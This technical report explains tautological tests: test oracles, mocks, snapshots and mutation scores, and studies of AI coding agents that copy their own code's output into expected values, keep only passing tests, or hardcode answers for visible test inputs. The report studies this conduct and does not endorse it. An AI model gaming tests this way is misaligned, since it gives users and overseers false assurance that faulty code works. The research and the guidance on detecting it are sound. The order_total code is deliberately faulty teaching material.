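# Tautological tests: when AI coding agents rewrite mocks, fixtures and snapshots to match their own code

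## How an automated test decides between pass and fail

An automated test is a short program that runs part of another program and compares the result with an expected one. The test passes if the two match and fails if they differ. Programmers group tests into suites, often of thousands, and run the whole suite after each change to find out whether the change broke anything.

Since 2025, coding agents have taken over some of this work. A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands in a loop until it marks a programming task as done, and it often writes the tests as well as the code. A test is evidence that code works only if its expected result comes from somewhere other than that code. When one agent writes both the code and the test, the expected result may simply repeat what the code does. The test is then tautological, meaning it passes whether or not the code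 does what anybody intended. This happens through ordinary testing techniques, most of which are older than language models.

### The parts of a test

Here is a function that decides whether a person is an adult, with one test for it, both in the programming language Python:

```python
def is_adult(age):
    return age >= 18

def test_eighteen_is_adult():
    age = 18                  # set up
    result = is_adult(age)    # run
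    assert result == True     # compare
```

The function `is_adult` is the code under test. *Anatomy of a test*, from the manual for the widely used Python testing tool pytest, divides a test into four steps: arrange, act, assert and cleanup. Arranging sets up everything the test needs, which here is one number but could be a running database with a dozen invented customers. The act is the single call whose effect the test checks. The assertion compares that effect with an expectation, and cleanup removes anything that might disturb the next test.

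A test fails if an assertion is false or the code crashes, and otherwise it passes. A test with no assertions therefore passes whenever the code finishes without crashing. An assertion holds whenever its two sides match, no matter where the value on the right came from. In the example, that value is `True` because people count as adults from eighteen, a rule that comes from outside the program. The file would look the same if the programmer had instead run the function, seen `True` and copied it into the test.

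### The test oracle

A test oracle decides whether a test passes or fails. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) defines it as a procedure that distinguishes a program's correct behaviour from its incorrect behaviour. The oracle problem is the difficulty of getting one. Researchers have worked for decades on generating test inputs automatically, with much success, but Barr and colleagues point out that these inputs are of limited use without a way to decide whether the outputs are right.

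Their formal treatment is short and worth having. An oracle D is a function that takes a record of what went into a program and what came out, and returns true or false. It is a partial function, meaning that for some inputs it gives no verdict. Alongside it they define an ideal oracle G, the "ground truth", which always gives the right answer and which nobody possesses except in trivial cases. Then, for a record *a*:

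- D is sound if D(a) ⇒ G(a), so that whatever the oracle accepts really is correct;
- D is complete if G(a) ⇒ D(a), so that the oracle accepts everything that is correct.

A tautological test has an unsound oracle, so it can pass faulty code without warning. An incomplete oracle instead fails correct code, and these false alarms annoy people and get noticed.

Barr and colleagues sorted 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 by where the oracle comes from. The largest group, 317, dealt with specified oracles, which check a program against a formal statement of what it should do. Another 245 dealt with derived oracles, which someone extracts from documentation, a second implementation written independently, or a known relation between outputs. For example, a program that computes eˣ should give two numbers whose product is 1 when run on 0.3 and −0.3, and a tester can check this without knowing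 either number. Implicit oracles, the subject of 76 publications, rely on general knowledge, such as that a crash is nearly always a fault. The remaining 56 dealt with testing without an automatic oracle, where a person has to look at the output and decide whether it is correct. Barr and colleagues thought most testing in industry was done this way.

The most important derived oracle for the rest of this report is the previous version of the same program. Regression testing checks that a change has not disturbed existing behaviour, and it assumes that the old version was right. That assumption is often correct, but the comparison does not test it, so a fault already in the old version becomes part of the expected behaviour.

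### Stand-ins for the rest of the system

Unlike `is_adult`, most code calls something else, such as a database, a clock or a payment service, and these dependencies make testing harder. According to *Test Double Patterns* (Meszaros, 2007), the real component may be unavailable or slow, may have unwanted side effects, or may not produce the result the test needs. For example, a tester cannot easily make a bank's server fail at the right moment. Testers can replace the real component with a test double, which Meszaros named after the stunt double in films. The test double only has to accept the same calls as the real component, and need not behave exactly like it.

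Meszaros distinguishes five kinds.

| Kind | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dummy | Fills a required slot and plays no further part | An empty value in place of a customer whom the test never looks at |
| Stub | Returns prepared answers | A web client that reports an error on the first download and delivers a file on the second |
| Spy | Works like a stub and also records the calls it receives, for the test to inspect later | A mail sender that keeps a list of the messages it received |
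| Mock | Checks the calls it receives against expectations | A data store that fails the test unless the code saves file 10 exactly once |
| Fake | Does the real job in a simpler way | A database held in memory |

*Understanding and Characterizing Mock Assertions in Unit Tests* (Zhu, Terragni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of why a test might check calls. A program downloads a file, tries again if the download fails, saves the file to a database and returns true. The test uses a stub that makes the first download fail and the second succeed. An ordinary assertion can confirm only that the program returned true, because the file goes to the database and not back to the test. A program that returned true without saving anything would pass. The test therefore also checks that the recorded calls include two downloads, an address ending in the right file number, and one save with something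 in it.

Meszaros points out that a test with doubles exercises the code in a different configuration from the one real users will meet, and he advises keeping at least one test that runs without any double. He also warns against replacing the part the test is meant to check, a common mistake among people new to stubs.

Writers use these terms inconsistently. In *Mocks, Fakes, Stubs and Dummies* (2008), Meszaros tabulated other authors' usage and found that some used "fake", "dummy" or "mock" for what he calls a stub. Many programmers now say "mock" for all five kinds of test double. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) also uses the word this way, and its counts include all five.

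### Answers kept in files

Expected values and prepared surroundings are often too bulky to sit inside the test, so programmers store them separately.

A fixture is the data, files or state prepared for a test. It may be an environment, such as a database with known settings, or content, such as a data set. The pytest page *About fixtures* suggests keeping data files in the same directory as the tests.

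The first run of a snapshot test saves whatever the program produces as a snapshot, and later runs compare new output with that saved copy. This is pure regression testing. As Fujita, Tomizawa and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing*, it detects differences without verifying that the current state is correct. The *Snapshot Testing* guide for Jest, a popular JavaScript testing tool, tells developers to keep the snapshot text files in the project next to the tests and to review them like code.

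Golden files serve much the same purpose. They are reference outputs, usually kept in their own directory, that a separate command can rewrite. With gotest.tools' *golden* (2023), a Go library, adding the `-update` option to the test command overwrites the expected output with the actual output.

A recorded network response is in effect a machine-written stub that stands in for a remote server. The first time a test runs, the Python library VCR.py lets it contact the real server and saves the requests and responses to a file called a cassette. On later runs, VCR.py plays back the saved responses without any network traffic.

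Snapshots, golden files, cassettes and fixture data are ordinary files, nearly always text, and the doubles and assertions are source code. Anyone with write access to the project can edit any of them. Changing a snapshot or a cassette can make a failing test pass without altering the test itself, so reviewers can easily overlook the change.

### The agent's loop

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes three phases of its coding agent's work that blend into one another: gathering context, taking action and verifying results, which often means running the tests. The underlying mechanics are much the same across products. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* explains that at each step the language model either requests a tool call, such as a command to run, or writes a final message to the user. After a request, the surrounding program carries out the call, adds the output to the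 text the model has read so far, and queries the model again.

On a task with tests, the model typically edits a function, runs the suite and gets a failure, perhaps that a test expected `True` and got `False`. With this message now in its input, the model makes another edit and runs the suite again. It repeats this until every test passes, then tells the user that the work is done. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* says such a loop stops when Claude judges that it has completed the task or needs more context, so an agent can stop with tests still failing or carry on after they pass.

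The failure message in that run shows two values that disagree, but not which of them is wrong. The agent can make the suite pass by correcting the function, changing the expected value, regenerating the snapshot or changing what the stub returns. It can usually do any of these, because a project's code, tests, doubles, fixtures and snapshots are normally kept in one repository (the shared folder that holds a project and its history), and the agent needs write access to that repository to do its job.

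Coding agents routinely edit tests as well as the code being tested. Hora and Robbes examined over 1.2 million commits, or saved sets of changes, made during 2025 in 2,168 repositories that had configuration files for coding agents. Of the commits by agents, 23% added or changed test files, compared with 13% of the other commits. Hora and Robbes identified agents by name in the author or co-author field, so the second group includes any agent work that wasn't labelled this way. Most edits to tests are also ones a careful programmer would make, since new features need new tests.

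### Measuring the tests themselves

A test suite can pass because the code is good or because the tests are weak, and programmers commonly use two measures to tell which.

Code coverage is the percentage of the code that runs during the tests. It usually counts individual statements, though some versions count branches or whole functions. Coverage is easy to measure and widely used, but it shows only that code ran. Suppose the test above called `is_adult(30)` and had no assertion. The function's single line would run, so its coverage would be 100%, but the test would still pass with almost any mistake in that line that didn't cause a crash.

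Mutation testing is a stricter check, in which a tool plants a small fault in the code, runs the tests, notes whether any fail, restores the code and repeats with another fault. Each faulty version is called a mutant. The tests kill a mutant if at least one of them fails; otherwise it survives. Stryker, a mutation testing tool popular with JavaScript programmers, uses an age check much like the one above as an example. One mutant replaces "at least 18" with "more than 18". The test for an eighteen-year-old then gets `False` and fails, which kills the mutant. Another mutant makes the function return `True` for everybody, and it survives because the test doesn't check anyone under eighteen. Adding a test that expects `False` for a seventeen-year-old kills this second mutant. The version of the test with no assertion kills neither mutant.

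The mutation score summarises the results:

mutation score = (killed + timed out) / (killed + timed out + survived + not covered)

Say a tool plants 20 mutants. The tests kill 11, one mutant sends the program into an endless loop, 5 survive, and 3 are in code that no test runs. The score is (11 + 1) / (11 + 1 + 5 + 3) = 12/20, or 60%. Stryker's *Mutant states and metrics* explains that a timeout counts as a detection because a suite that never finishes would also alert the developers. The calculation excludes mutants that don't compile or that make the test run itself break down. Another version of the score also leaves out mutants in code that no test runs, which gives 12/17, or about 71%.

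Statement coverage and mutation score can differ widely. Fujita and colleagues measured both on popular JavaScript projects that use snapshot tests. Median statement coverage was 86.7% across 249 repositories, while the median mutation score was 36.5%, though the comparison is loose because the mutation tool worked on only 51 of the repositories. Counting only faults planted in covered code gives a tighter figure, a median score of 68.4%. In a typical project, about three in ten of the faults planted in code that the tests ran made no test fail. Some of those faults may have changed nothing that a test could observe, but hardly all of them.

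Mutation testing measures whether the tests react when the code changes, not whether their expectations were right. If the rule for `is_adult` should have been twenty-one, the tests at eighteen and seventeen would still kill both of Stryker's mutants, and the test at eighteen would fail when somebody corrected the function.

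## What makes a test tautological

Programmers complained about tautological tests long before coding agents existed, mostly in arguments about mocks. *Testing and Tautologies* (2007), a blog post, takes up the common objection that a mock-based test has to change whenever the code changes, and so seems only to repeat it. The post also mentions a comparison with double-entry bookkeeping. A bookkeeper records every transaction in two places, and a mismatch between the totals reveals a mistake. A test similarly works out the expected result a second time. This check doesn't work if the bookkeeper copies the second entry from the first, because the totals will then match even when the first entry is wrong.

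### The definition

A tautological test passes whether or not the code does what someone intended, because the test's expected results or its setup come from that same code.

*Programs, Tests, and Oracles* (Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl, 2011) uses "specification" to mean the true requirements, which a written document may get wrong. A program is an attempt to implement the specification, and an oracle approximates it. Formally, an oracle is only a relation between tests and programs, and its definition doesn't include the specification. Whether an oracle reflects the requirements therefore depends entirely on how its author derived it. In a tautological test, the oracle approximates the program instead of the specification.

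In terms of probability, the test then satisfies

P(pass | code is right) = P(pass | code is wrong)

These probabilities describe the process that produces the code and the test together, not a single finished test file. If an agent writes the same function a hundred times, gets it right 80 times and wrong 20 times, and each time runs the function and pastes the output into a test, all hundred tests pass. Each test could still catch a later change, but its first pass is no evidence that the function is right. Exactly equal probabilities are the extreme case, and many real tests come close.

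### The order-total example

A shop specifies three steps for calculating an order's total: add the prices, take 10% off if the subtotal is at least 100, then add tax at the rate a tax service returns. The function below has a small bug that limits the discount to subtotals above 100. Four tests follow it. `Mock` is Python's general-purpose test double, which can return prepared answers and record calls.

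```python
from unittest.mock import Mock

def order_total(prices, tax_service):
    total = sum(prices)
    if total > 100:                    # should be >= 100
        total = total * 0.9
    return total * (1 + tax_service.rate())

def stub_tax():
    tax = Mock()
    tax.rate.return_value = 0.20
    return tax

def test_total_is_108():
    assert order_total([60, 40], stub_tax()) == 108

def test_total_is_120():
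    assert order_total([60, 40], stub_tax()) == 120

def test_asks_for_rate_once():
    tax = stub_tax()
    order_total([60, 40], tax)
    tax.rate.assert_called_once()

def test_with_function_replaced():
    order_total = Mock(return_value=108)
    assert order_total([60, 40], stub_tax()) == 108
```

The table shows each test's result on this faulty function, on a corrected version, and on a useless version that calls the tax service and then returns 0.

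| Test | Correct code | Faulty code | Code that returns 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects 108, from the specification | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Expects 120, recorded from the faulty code | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Checks only that the code called the tax service once | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Replaces `order_total` itself with a test double | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Whoever wrote the test that **expects 108** worked from the specification. The prices total 100, which qualifies for the discount and leaves 90, and 20% tax brings that to 108. The faulty code skips the discount and returns 120, so the test correctly fails. But even this test relies on the stub. If the real service gave the rate as 20 and not 0.20, code that applies the discount would charge this customer 1,890 and still pass the test, because the stub contains the same wrong assumption. The stub is an example of what the definition means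 by surroundings that derive from the code.

**Expects 120.** The test's author ran the faulty function and copied its answer. This test is tautological, yet it fails on two of the three versions, including the correct one. It has the same form as the test that expects 108, since both compare the result with an exact number. In *All Smoke, No Alarm*, Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026) sorted agents' tests by the form of their assertions and put equality checks among the strong ones. They caution that this classification confirms only that such a check exists, and it may still check the wrong property.

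The test that **checks the call** passes on all three versions, even when the customer pays nothing, because each version requests the rate once. Whether to call such a test tautological is an old dispute. In *TTDD*, Fabio Pereira describes his test for a class that fetches a list of cars. The test set up one call and verified another, and those two lines matched the two lines of the class almost word for word. He concluded that such tests mirror the implementation and reveal little about behaviour. J. B. Rainsberger replied in *The Curious Case of Tautological TDD* that the whole purpose of that class was to pass the right request to the right service, so the test checked something essential.

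Rainsberger's argument also applies to the order total. Suppose a fourth version hardcodes a 20% tax rate and never contacts the service. It passes the test that expects 108 but fails the call test. The specification requires the service's rate, so the call test checks a real requirement, though a different one from the total. The word "once" is harder to justify because the specification does not limit the number of calls. If the author took that number from the code, that part of the test is tautological.

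The last test **replaces the function** with a double, so `order_total` never runs. The test sets the double to return 108 and then checks that it returned 108. Rainsberger thinks everyone who uses test doubles eventually writes a test like this, usually with the mistake hidden among many lines of setup.

### A pass as evidence

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a pass should raise confidence in the code:

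P(right | pass) = P(pass | right) × P(right) / [P(pass | right) × P(right) + P(pass | wrong) × P(wrong)]

Suppose code has an 80% chance of being right before any test runs, and a test always passes right code but also passes wrong code 30% of the time. Out of 100 such functions, all 80 right ones pass, and so do 6 of the 20 wrong ones. A passing function therefore has an 80/86, or about 93%, chance of being right. If the test instead passes right and wrong code equally often, the proportion of right functions among those that pass is still 80%, even after a hundred such tests.

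The test that expects 120 shows why the calculation has to include how a test was produced. Anyone who knew the specification could read a pass on that test as proof that the code was wrong. But someone who sees only a passing suite, and knows that the agent records its expected values from its own code, learns nothing about whether the code is correct.

A starting figure of 80% is realistic for current agents. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten agents chains of 20 programming requests and graded every request with hidden tests. The agents completed between 66% and 84% of the individual requests. They submitted work once their own tests passed, but Cuadron and Gupta found that those tests barely lowered the chance of a missed mistake. This means the tests were almost as likely to pass when the code was wrong as when it was right. The tests could have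 been tautological or merely thin, since either would produce this result.

### Sorting tests by their results

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, classify tests by running each one on a faulty version of the code and on a reference version without the fault, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | Passes on the reference version | Fails on the reference version |
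|---|---|---|
| **Fails on the faulty version** | Fault-revealing: expects 108 | Invalid: none of the four |
| **Passes on the faulty version** | Weak: checks the call; replaces the function | Fault-enforcing: expects 120 |

An invalid test would expect 110, perhaps because its author treated 10% off and 20% added as a net 10% increase. It would fail on both versions.

Tools that generate tests commonly keep a test only if it passes on the current code. Charoosaei and colleagues point out that if this code is faulty, every surviving test must be weak or fault-enforcing, because fault-revealing tests fail and the tool repairs or discards them. In their own experiment, they also kept tests that still failed after several repair attempts, but fault-enforcing tests outnumbered fault-revealing ones several times over. Fault-enforcing tests are also hard to recognise because only a corrected version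 of the code exposes them, and no such version exists when an agent writes the test.

A test's category depends on the fault in question. If the code gave the discount from 90 upwards, an order of exactly 100 would still come to 108, so the test that expects 108 would be weak with respect to that fault. The category also depends on the test's results, regardless of where its expected value came from. A person who misreads the specification can write a fault-enforcing test without seeing the code. An agent that records its expected value from correct code gets 108, and its file is identical to the one written from the specification. The four categories therefore don't determine whether a test is tautological, which depends on where its expected value came from.

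### Vacuous, weak and flaky tests

A vacuous test passes no matter what the code under test does. The test that replaces the function is vacuous, unlike the test that expects 120. Staats and colleagues noticed that an older formal framework for testing allowed vacuous tests. It required only that correct programs pass, and they always pass if the oracle always returns true.

Some tautological tests fall between these two. In the pattern that the blog post *The Test the Agent Wrote That Tests Nothing* calls "assertion laundering", the test computes its expected value with the same helper function as the code. For example, if `order_total` gets its discount from a function called `discounted`, the test calls `discounted` too. A fault in that helper changes the expected and actual values equally, so the test passes on both the correct and the faulty version, though it would still fail on the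 version that returns 0.

In ordinary usage, a weak test checks something true but undemanding, such as that the total is greater than zero. This expectation comes from knowing that shops charge for their goods, not from the code, so the test catches a version that returns 0. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) describes a related weakness in agents that understand the specification perfectly. The agent writes correct code but tests only the behaviour it thought of, so a later change can break untested behaviour without any test failing. Adding tests helps with these weaknesses if the expected values come from outside the code, but not if they are recorded from faulty code.

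A flaky test passes on some runs and fails on others with the same code, perhaps because the test contacts the real tax service and the connection sometimes drops. Flakiness barely weakens the evidence from a pass. If the test in the Bayes example also failed at random one time in ten, it would pass right code 90% of the time and wrong code 27% of the time. The ratio of these rates is the same as before, so a pass still raises the probability that the code is right from 80% to 93%. A failure would no longer prove the code wrong, since it would leave a 35% chance that the code is right.

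The dependence can also run from test to code. An agent that can see the test expecting 108 might write a function that returns 108 for the prices 60 and 40 and handles no other order properly. Sion and April cite an experiment in which some agents' programs had memorised the test inputs in this way. The test is sound, because its expected value came from the specification, but passing it is no longer evidence that the code is correct. A new test with prices of 70 and 30, and the right answer worked out by hand, would expose the memorised answer. New inputs don't fix a tautological test, though, if the agent gets the new expected value by running its own code, because the test will still pass.

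Sion and April measure how far success on visible tests overstates correctness by the "evaluation gap":

gap = P(program passes the visible tests) − P(program passes the hidden tests)

The hidden tests must come from the same specification as the visible ones, and the agent must never see them. A higher pass rate on the visible tests than on the hidden ones doesn't show whether the tests depend on the code or the code depends on the tests, because visible tests that cover too little also produce this gap.

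### Tests that record behaviour on purpose

A respectable technique, the characterization test, seems to count as tautological under this definition. Michael Feathers, a writer on old and poorly tested software, coined the term for a test that describes what existing code does. In *Characterization Testing* he demonstrates it on a badly written function that seems to strip HTML tags from text. He first writes a test with an expected value he knows is wrong, `null`. The test fails, and the failure message shows that the function returned "plain text". He pastes that value into the test, which now passes, and gives the test a name that describes the behaviour.

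Feathers admits that this looks like "cheating in some way", but argues that the test has a different purpose. Someone about to reorganise code that nobody fully understands needs to know whether its behaviour has changed, so the present behaviour is the right standard. He also recalls fixing a bug early in his career and hearing complaints from users who had come to depend on it. He argues that once a system is in use, it becomes in a way its own specification.

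I think the defence succeeds, provided that everyone reads a pass in the way Feathers intends.

The test that expects 120 is accurate if its author presents it as a record that the function currently returns 120 for this order. It becomes tautological when someone counts it as a check of the discount rule. In *Working Effectively with Legacy Code*, quoted in *quote characterization tests* (2016), Feathers advises programmers who find surprising behaviour to keep the test but mark it as suspicious and find out more. An agent that pastes its own code's output into a test with a name like `test_discount_applies_at_100` leaves out that mark.

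Mark Seemann, a programmer who often uses the technique, writes in *Empirical Characterization Testing* (2025) that he is uneasy about changing a test to make it pass, because he might accidentally replace a proper assertion with a tautological one. He sometimes writes the assertion he believes is correct, watches it pass, and then breaks the code on purpose to confirm that the test fails. One of his tests had three assertions, so he broke the code in three different ways. Like mutation testing, this catches assertions that check nothing, but not assertions that expect the wrong result.

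### A snapshot before and after the first change

A snapshot test has the same problem when the tool first records the snapshot. The comparison cannot fail then, so a pass leaves the chance that the code is right at 80%. After that, the test can detect changes in the output. Suppose a programmer rewrites `order_total`, and the rewrite has a one-in-ten chance of changing the output, never for the better. Before the tests run, the chance that the new code is right drops to 72%. If the snapshot test would catch any such change, a pass brings the figure back to 80%.

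When a snapshot test passes, it justifies no more confidence in the code than the recorded version deserved. Only a comparison with an outside standard can add to that confidence, such as a person checking a stored total against the specification.

Barr and colleagues note that when requirements change, the new oracle must give a different verdict from the old one on at least one input. Some old snapshots should then fail, and updating them is correct.

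### One misunderstanding, two authors

Two agents can make the same mistake without copying from each other. Suppose one agent writes `order_total`, and a second agent, in a fresh conversation, writes the tests from the specification without seeing the code. If both run on the same language model, and that model tends to read "at least 100" as "more than 100", the code returns 120 and the test expects 120.

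Strictly, this test falls outside the definition, because its expectation comes from a misreading it shares with the code, not from the code. But a pass is equally weak evidence that the code is correct. Sion and April call this a common-mode failure and cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately developed versions of a program failed in correlated ways. The distinction matters because hiding the code from the test's author prevents copying but not a shared misreading.

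Shared errors also limit what a second test can add. If two tests each pass wrong code 30% of the time and their blind spots are independent, both pass it only 9% of the time, and two passes raise the chance that the code is correct from 80% to about 98%. With identical blind spots, the second pass adds nothing, and the chance stays at the 93% reached after the first. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) makes the same argument about AI reviewers, who jointly miss faults at a rate closer to that of a single reviewer as their errors become more correlated.

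*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) reports how often two attempts share an error. Language models translated programming tasks into formal logic many times, and the experiment compared pairs of wrong translations. Two wrong translations into the same formal language had the same wrong meaning about 25% of the time on one set of tasks and 10% on another. When the two translations used deliberately different languages, the rates fell to about 22% and 6%. The experiment tested formal specifications rather than software tests, but the results suggest that repeated attempts share misreadings far too often to count as independent, and that changing the form of the answer helps only somewhat.

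Sion and April planted 46 faults in three small services to test whether using a different model helps. A verifier working in a fresh context detected more of the faults than the original agent's own tests did, and a verifier from another company did no better. But the original agent had understood the specifications correctly, so there was no shared misreading for the other company's model to catch.

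## Expected values copied from the code's own output

An agent can produce the test that expects 120 without a specification. It runs `order_total` on the prices 60 and 40, records the result as the expected value, and keeps the test because it passes. Testing tools worked this way long before language models could write code, and their documentation describes the process.

### Regression oracles

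*Automatic Generation of Unit Regression Tests* describes the procedure for Java programs. The tool builds a valid input, such as a small graph. It then calls methods the user has chosen to report the graph's state, and turns each return value into an assertion. Programmers run the test on later versions of the program to check that the behaviour hasn't changed. An expected value obtained this way is called a regression oracle.

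EvoSuite, a research tool for Java, searches for sets of inputs that cover as much of the code as possible. It then adds assertions that "concisely summarize the current behavior" (Fraser and Arcuri, *EvoSuite*, 2011).

The manual for Randoop (2024), another Java tool, describes two output files. One holds tests that reveal errors by checking rules every Java object should obey, such as that an object equals itself. The manual includes one such test that exposes a fault in Java's own collection classes. The other file holds regression tests, which record whatever the code currently returns. By default, they also record any error a method raises as correct behaviour, because Randoop has no information about which inputs the method is meant to accept. A binary search, for example, may rightly fail on an unsorted list.

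The fault in `order_total` breaks no general rule about objects, so a tool like this would record 120 as the expected value in a regression test. That does no harm if programmers use the regression tests as the manual recommends, to learn that behaviour has changed. They then investigate, and if the change was intentional, they discard the old tests and generate new ones.

### Language models that see faulty code

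Language models seemed to offer a solution because they can read names and comments as well as code. For example, a comment about a discount "from 100" shows what the programmer intended, even if the code does something else.

Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, tested whether faulty code makes models more likely to reject correct assertions. They showed four models a Java method and a test with a correct assertion, and asked whether the assertion was right. In some cases they had planted a fault in the method, but the intended behaviour was the same, so the answer should still have been yes. Given the whole class, GPT-4o-mini accepted 60% of the correct assertions when the code was correct and 47% when it was faulty. GPT-4o-mini is an old model and did poorly even with correct code, but GPT-5-mini, a later reasoning model, showed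 a bigger drop, from 92% to 65%. Warning GPT-4o-mini that the code might be buggy made little difference.

*Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation* (Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni, 2025) tested how well models write assertions, as opposed to judging them. It gave two older models the faulty code from 36 real Java bugs, along with an input known to trigger each bug. When the models saw the whole class, they wrote an assertion that failed on the faulty code and passed on the fixed code about 54% of the time. So models do not simply copy the behavior of the code they see, although these models had a lot of help because somebody had already found the input on which the two versions differ.

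In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five newer models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, write whole test suites. The models first wrote Python solutions to short programming tasks, and the researchers kept only the wrong solutions that passed at least half of the benchmark's own tests. The tests the models then wrote detected about 25% of the faults when written in a fresh conversation that contained only the task description, and about 14% when written in a conversation that already contained the faulty solution.

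Tests written from both the task description and the code detected only 1.9 percentage points more faults than tests written from the code alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. Models asked to reason step by step, check their own answers or summarise the code first wrote tests that detected 13 to 16 percentage points fewer faults than tests written from the description alone.

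The gap seems to come from the expected values. When tests were written after the code, they apparently reached the faults but recorded the faulty results as correct. Line coverage does not explain the gap, since the tests covered at least 95% of the lines on average in both settings. The tests written from the description did not reach the faults more often either, and with many models they reached them less often but still caught more.

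### Tests generated for faulty pull requests

Charoosaei and colleagues looked for the same effect in large, mature projects. They took 145 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared project) that developers had already merged into three Python libraries: SciPy for scientific computing, Qiskit for quantum computing and pandas for data analysis. The researchers treated the merged code as correct, and their experiment had four stages.

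1. The researchers planted 60,780 small faults, mostly in functions that the pull requests had changed.
2. They ran each project's own tests and kept only the faults that no test caught, since the project would probably have merged those changes.
3. They gave a language model up to eight attempts to write a test that told the faulty version from the correct one. If it never managed, they dropped the fault, because some planted changes make no observable difference.
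4. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, received the code from before the pull request, the faulty code from after it, and the differences between them. It never saw the correct version. It had up to six turns to write a test that ran the changed lines and passed.

The resulting tests fall into the four categories described earlier.

| | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-enforcing | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
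| Fault-revealing | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Weak | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |
| Number of tests | 3,483 | 3,355 | 9,578 |

In one SciPy example, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing optimizer, so calling the function with its default settings raised an error. The generated test expected that error, which anyone who used the library would find strange. Between 37% and 57% of the fault-enforcing tests expected an error, compared with 3% to 9% of the fault-revealing ones. These tests in effect followed Randoop's default. Even without the tests that expected errors, fault-enforcing tests outnumbered fault-revealing ones by between 2.6 and 4.3 to one.

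The percentages apply only to code that contains a fault the project's tests have missed. If one change in five had such a fault, about 2% to 3% of all generated tests would be fault-enforcing.

### Keeping only the tests that pass

Suppose the model in the last stage works from the shop's rules and writes the test that expects 108. The test fails, and the error message shows that the function returned 120. The model has been told to produce a passing test and can edit only the test. If it changes 108 to 120, the tool accepts the test. If it keeps 108 until its turns run out, an ordinary tool discards the test. In both cases the project loses the one test that had found the fault.

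The table includes tests that failed on the faulty code. An ordinary tool would keep only the passing tests, of which 21% in SciPy, 11% in Qiskit and 29% in pandas enforce the fault and the rest are weak.

This experiment cannot separate the effect of the rule from the model's own tendency to trust the code. The 2026 study by Konstantinou and colleagues partly can, because its models could repair only tests that didn't compile and had to leave failing assertions unchanged. Detection still fell from 25% to 14% when the models saw the faulty code, so the acceptance rule makes an existing problem worse.

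A coding agent can copy expected values from its code's output even when no tool makes it do so, since it usually works until the tests pass. In *Knowledge as Code*, Monperrus (2026) searched the logs of one developer's agents for distinctive values, such as numbers of three or more digits, that first appeared in the output of a program the agent had run and later in its code. Of 2,999 edits to test files, 19.1% contained such a value, about twice the 9.5% for other code files. Many of these edits may be harmless. An agent that queries a remote service and records the format of the reply has learned something about the outside world, and Monperrus presents the practice as a way of gaining knowledge. His count does not distinguish that case from an agent copying the output of its own function.

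### How long a wrong expectation lasts

Fault-enforcing tests would matter less if normal development soon exposed them. Charoosaei and colleagues checked whether it does by carrying 2,480 faults and their tests forward through as many as 49 later pull requests. Between 83% and 91% of the tests, depending on the project, still passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code at the end. They dropped nearly all the others from the study because somebody had rewritten the faulty lines. Only seven tests, all in pandas, began to detect their fault.

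These survival rates show that later work on the project almost never corrects the test. They don't measure how quickly real developers would have noticed the fault, because the researchers planted it again at every step. The projects' own tests eventually caught 36% of the faults in SciPy, but only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas.

A second simulation kept adding faults, along with tests that enforced them, as the project went on. The longest runs ended with more than 20 faults in the code. Depending on the project, a generated test still enforced 83% to 92% of the faults at the end, and the developers' own tests caught 14% to 30%. The second range is a lower bound because it excludes tests that failed only when all the faults were present. Those failures couldn't be traced to a particular fault, and counting them would raise the range to between 34% and 57%. The catch rates are also low partly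 because the researchers had picked faults that the developers' tests missed at the start.

The planted faults were all mechanical edits, such as swapping one arithmetic operator for another, which differ from the mistakes a programmer makes after misunderstanding a requirement. Charoosaei and colleagues think their rate of fault-revealing tests is, if anything, too high, because many of those tests caught obvious and unrealistic faults. They also used only one model to write the tests. A stronger model might detect more faults, or it might be better at following the instruction to produce a passing test. These limitations make the exact percentages uncertain, but fault-enforcing tests outnumbered fault-revealing ones in every project and for every common type of planted fault.

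### Expectations from memory

A model can also take its expected values from a source other than the code or a specification. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026) ran eight models on 22,374 variants of Java and Python programs from a public collection. For each model, they took programs on which all of its tests had passed, edited one line to change what the program did, and asked the model in a fresh session for a passing test suite for the new code.

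On average, only 66.5% of the new tests passed. One program counted the distinct strings in a list, and the change made it skip the last string. GPT-5.2 wrote a test with ten different strings and expected the answer 10, although the code it had just read would return 9. Like this test, 23,737 of the 23,977 failing tests passed on the original program, which the model had not seen in that session. Haroon and colleagues conclude that the models were recalling familiar programs from their training data.

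Some of the drop arose because the model had already succeeded on the starting programs, so a second attempt was likely to go worse. Edits that left the program's behaviour unchanged also lowered the pass rate, to 79%.

Expecting 10 is the reverse of copying the code's output, and whether it is a failure depends on which version of the code is right. Haroon and colleagues treat the changed line, which skips the last string, as a new requirement, so they count the expectation of 10 as a mistake. If a programmer had skipped the last string by accident, the same test would have revealed the fault. A tool that keeps only passing tests would discard the test in either case.

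Memory works as an oracle only for programs that resemble well-known ones. Nobody's training data contains the discount rule of one particular shop.

### Expectations from a specification

The remaining source of expected values is a statement of what the program should do. Ma and Eisty (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, tested this approach on ten real bugs in a Java library. For each bug, they compared the faulty and fixed code and wrote a requirement in everyday language. They gave five models the requirement and the method's name and types, but no code or examples, and each model wrote a function to compute the correct answer.

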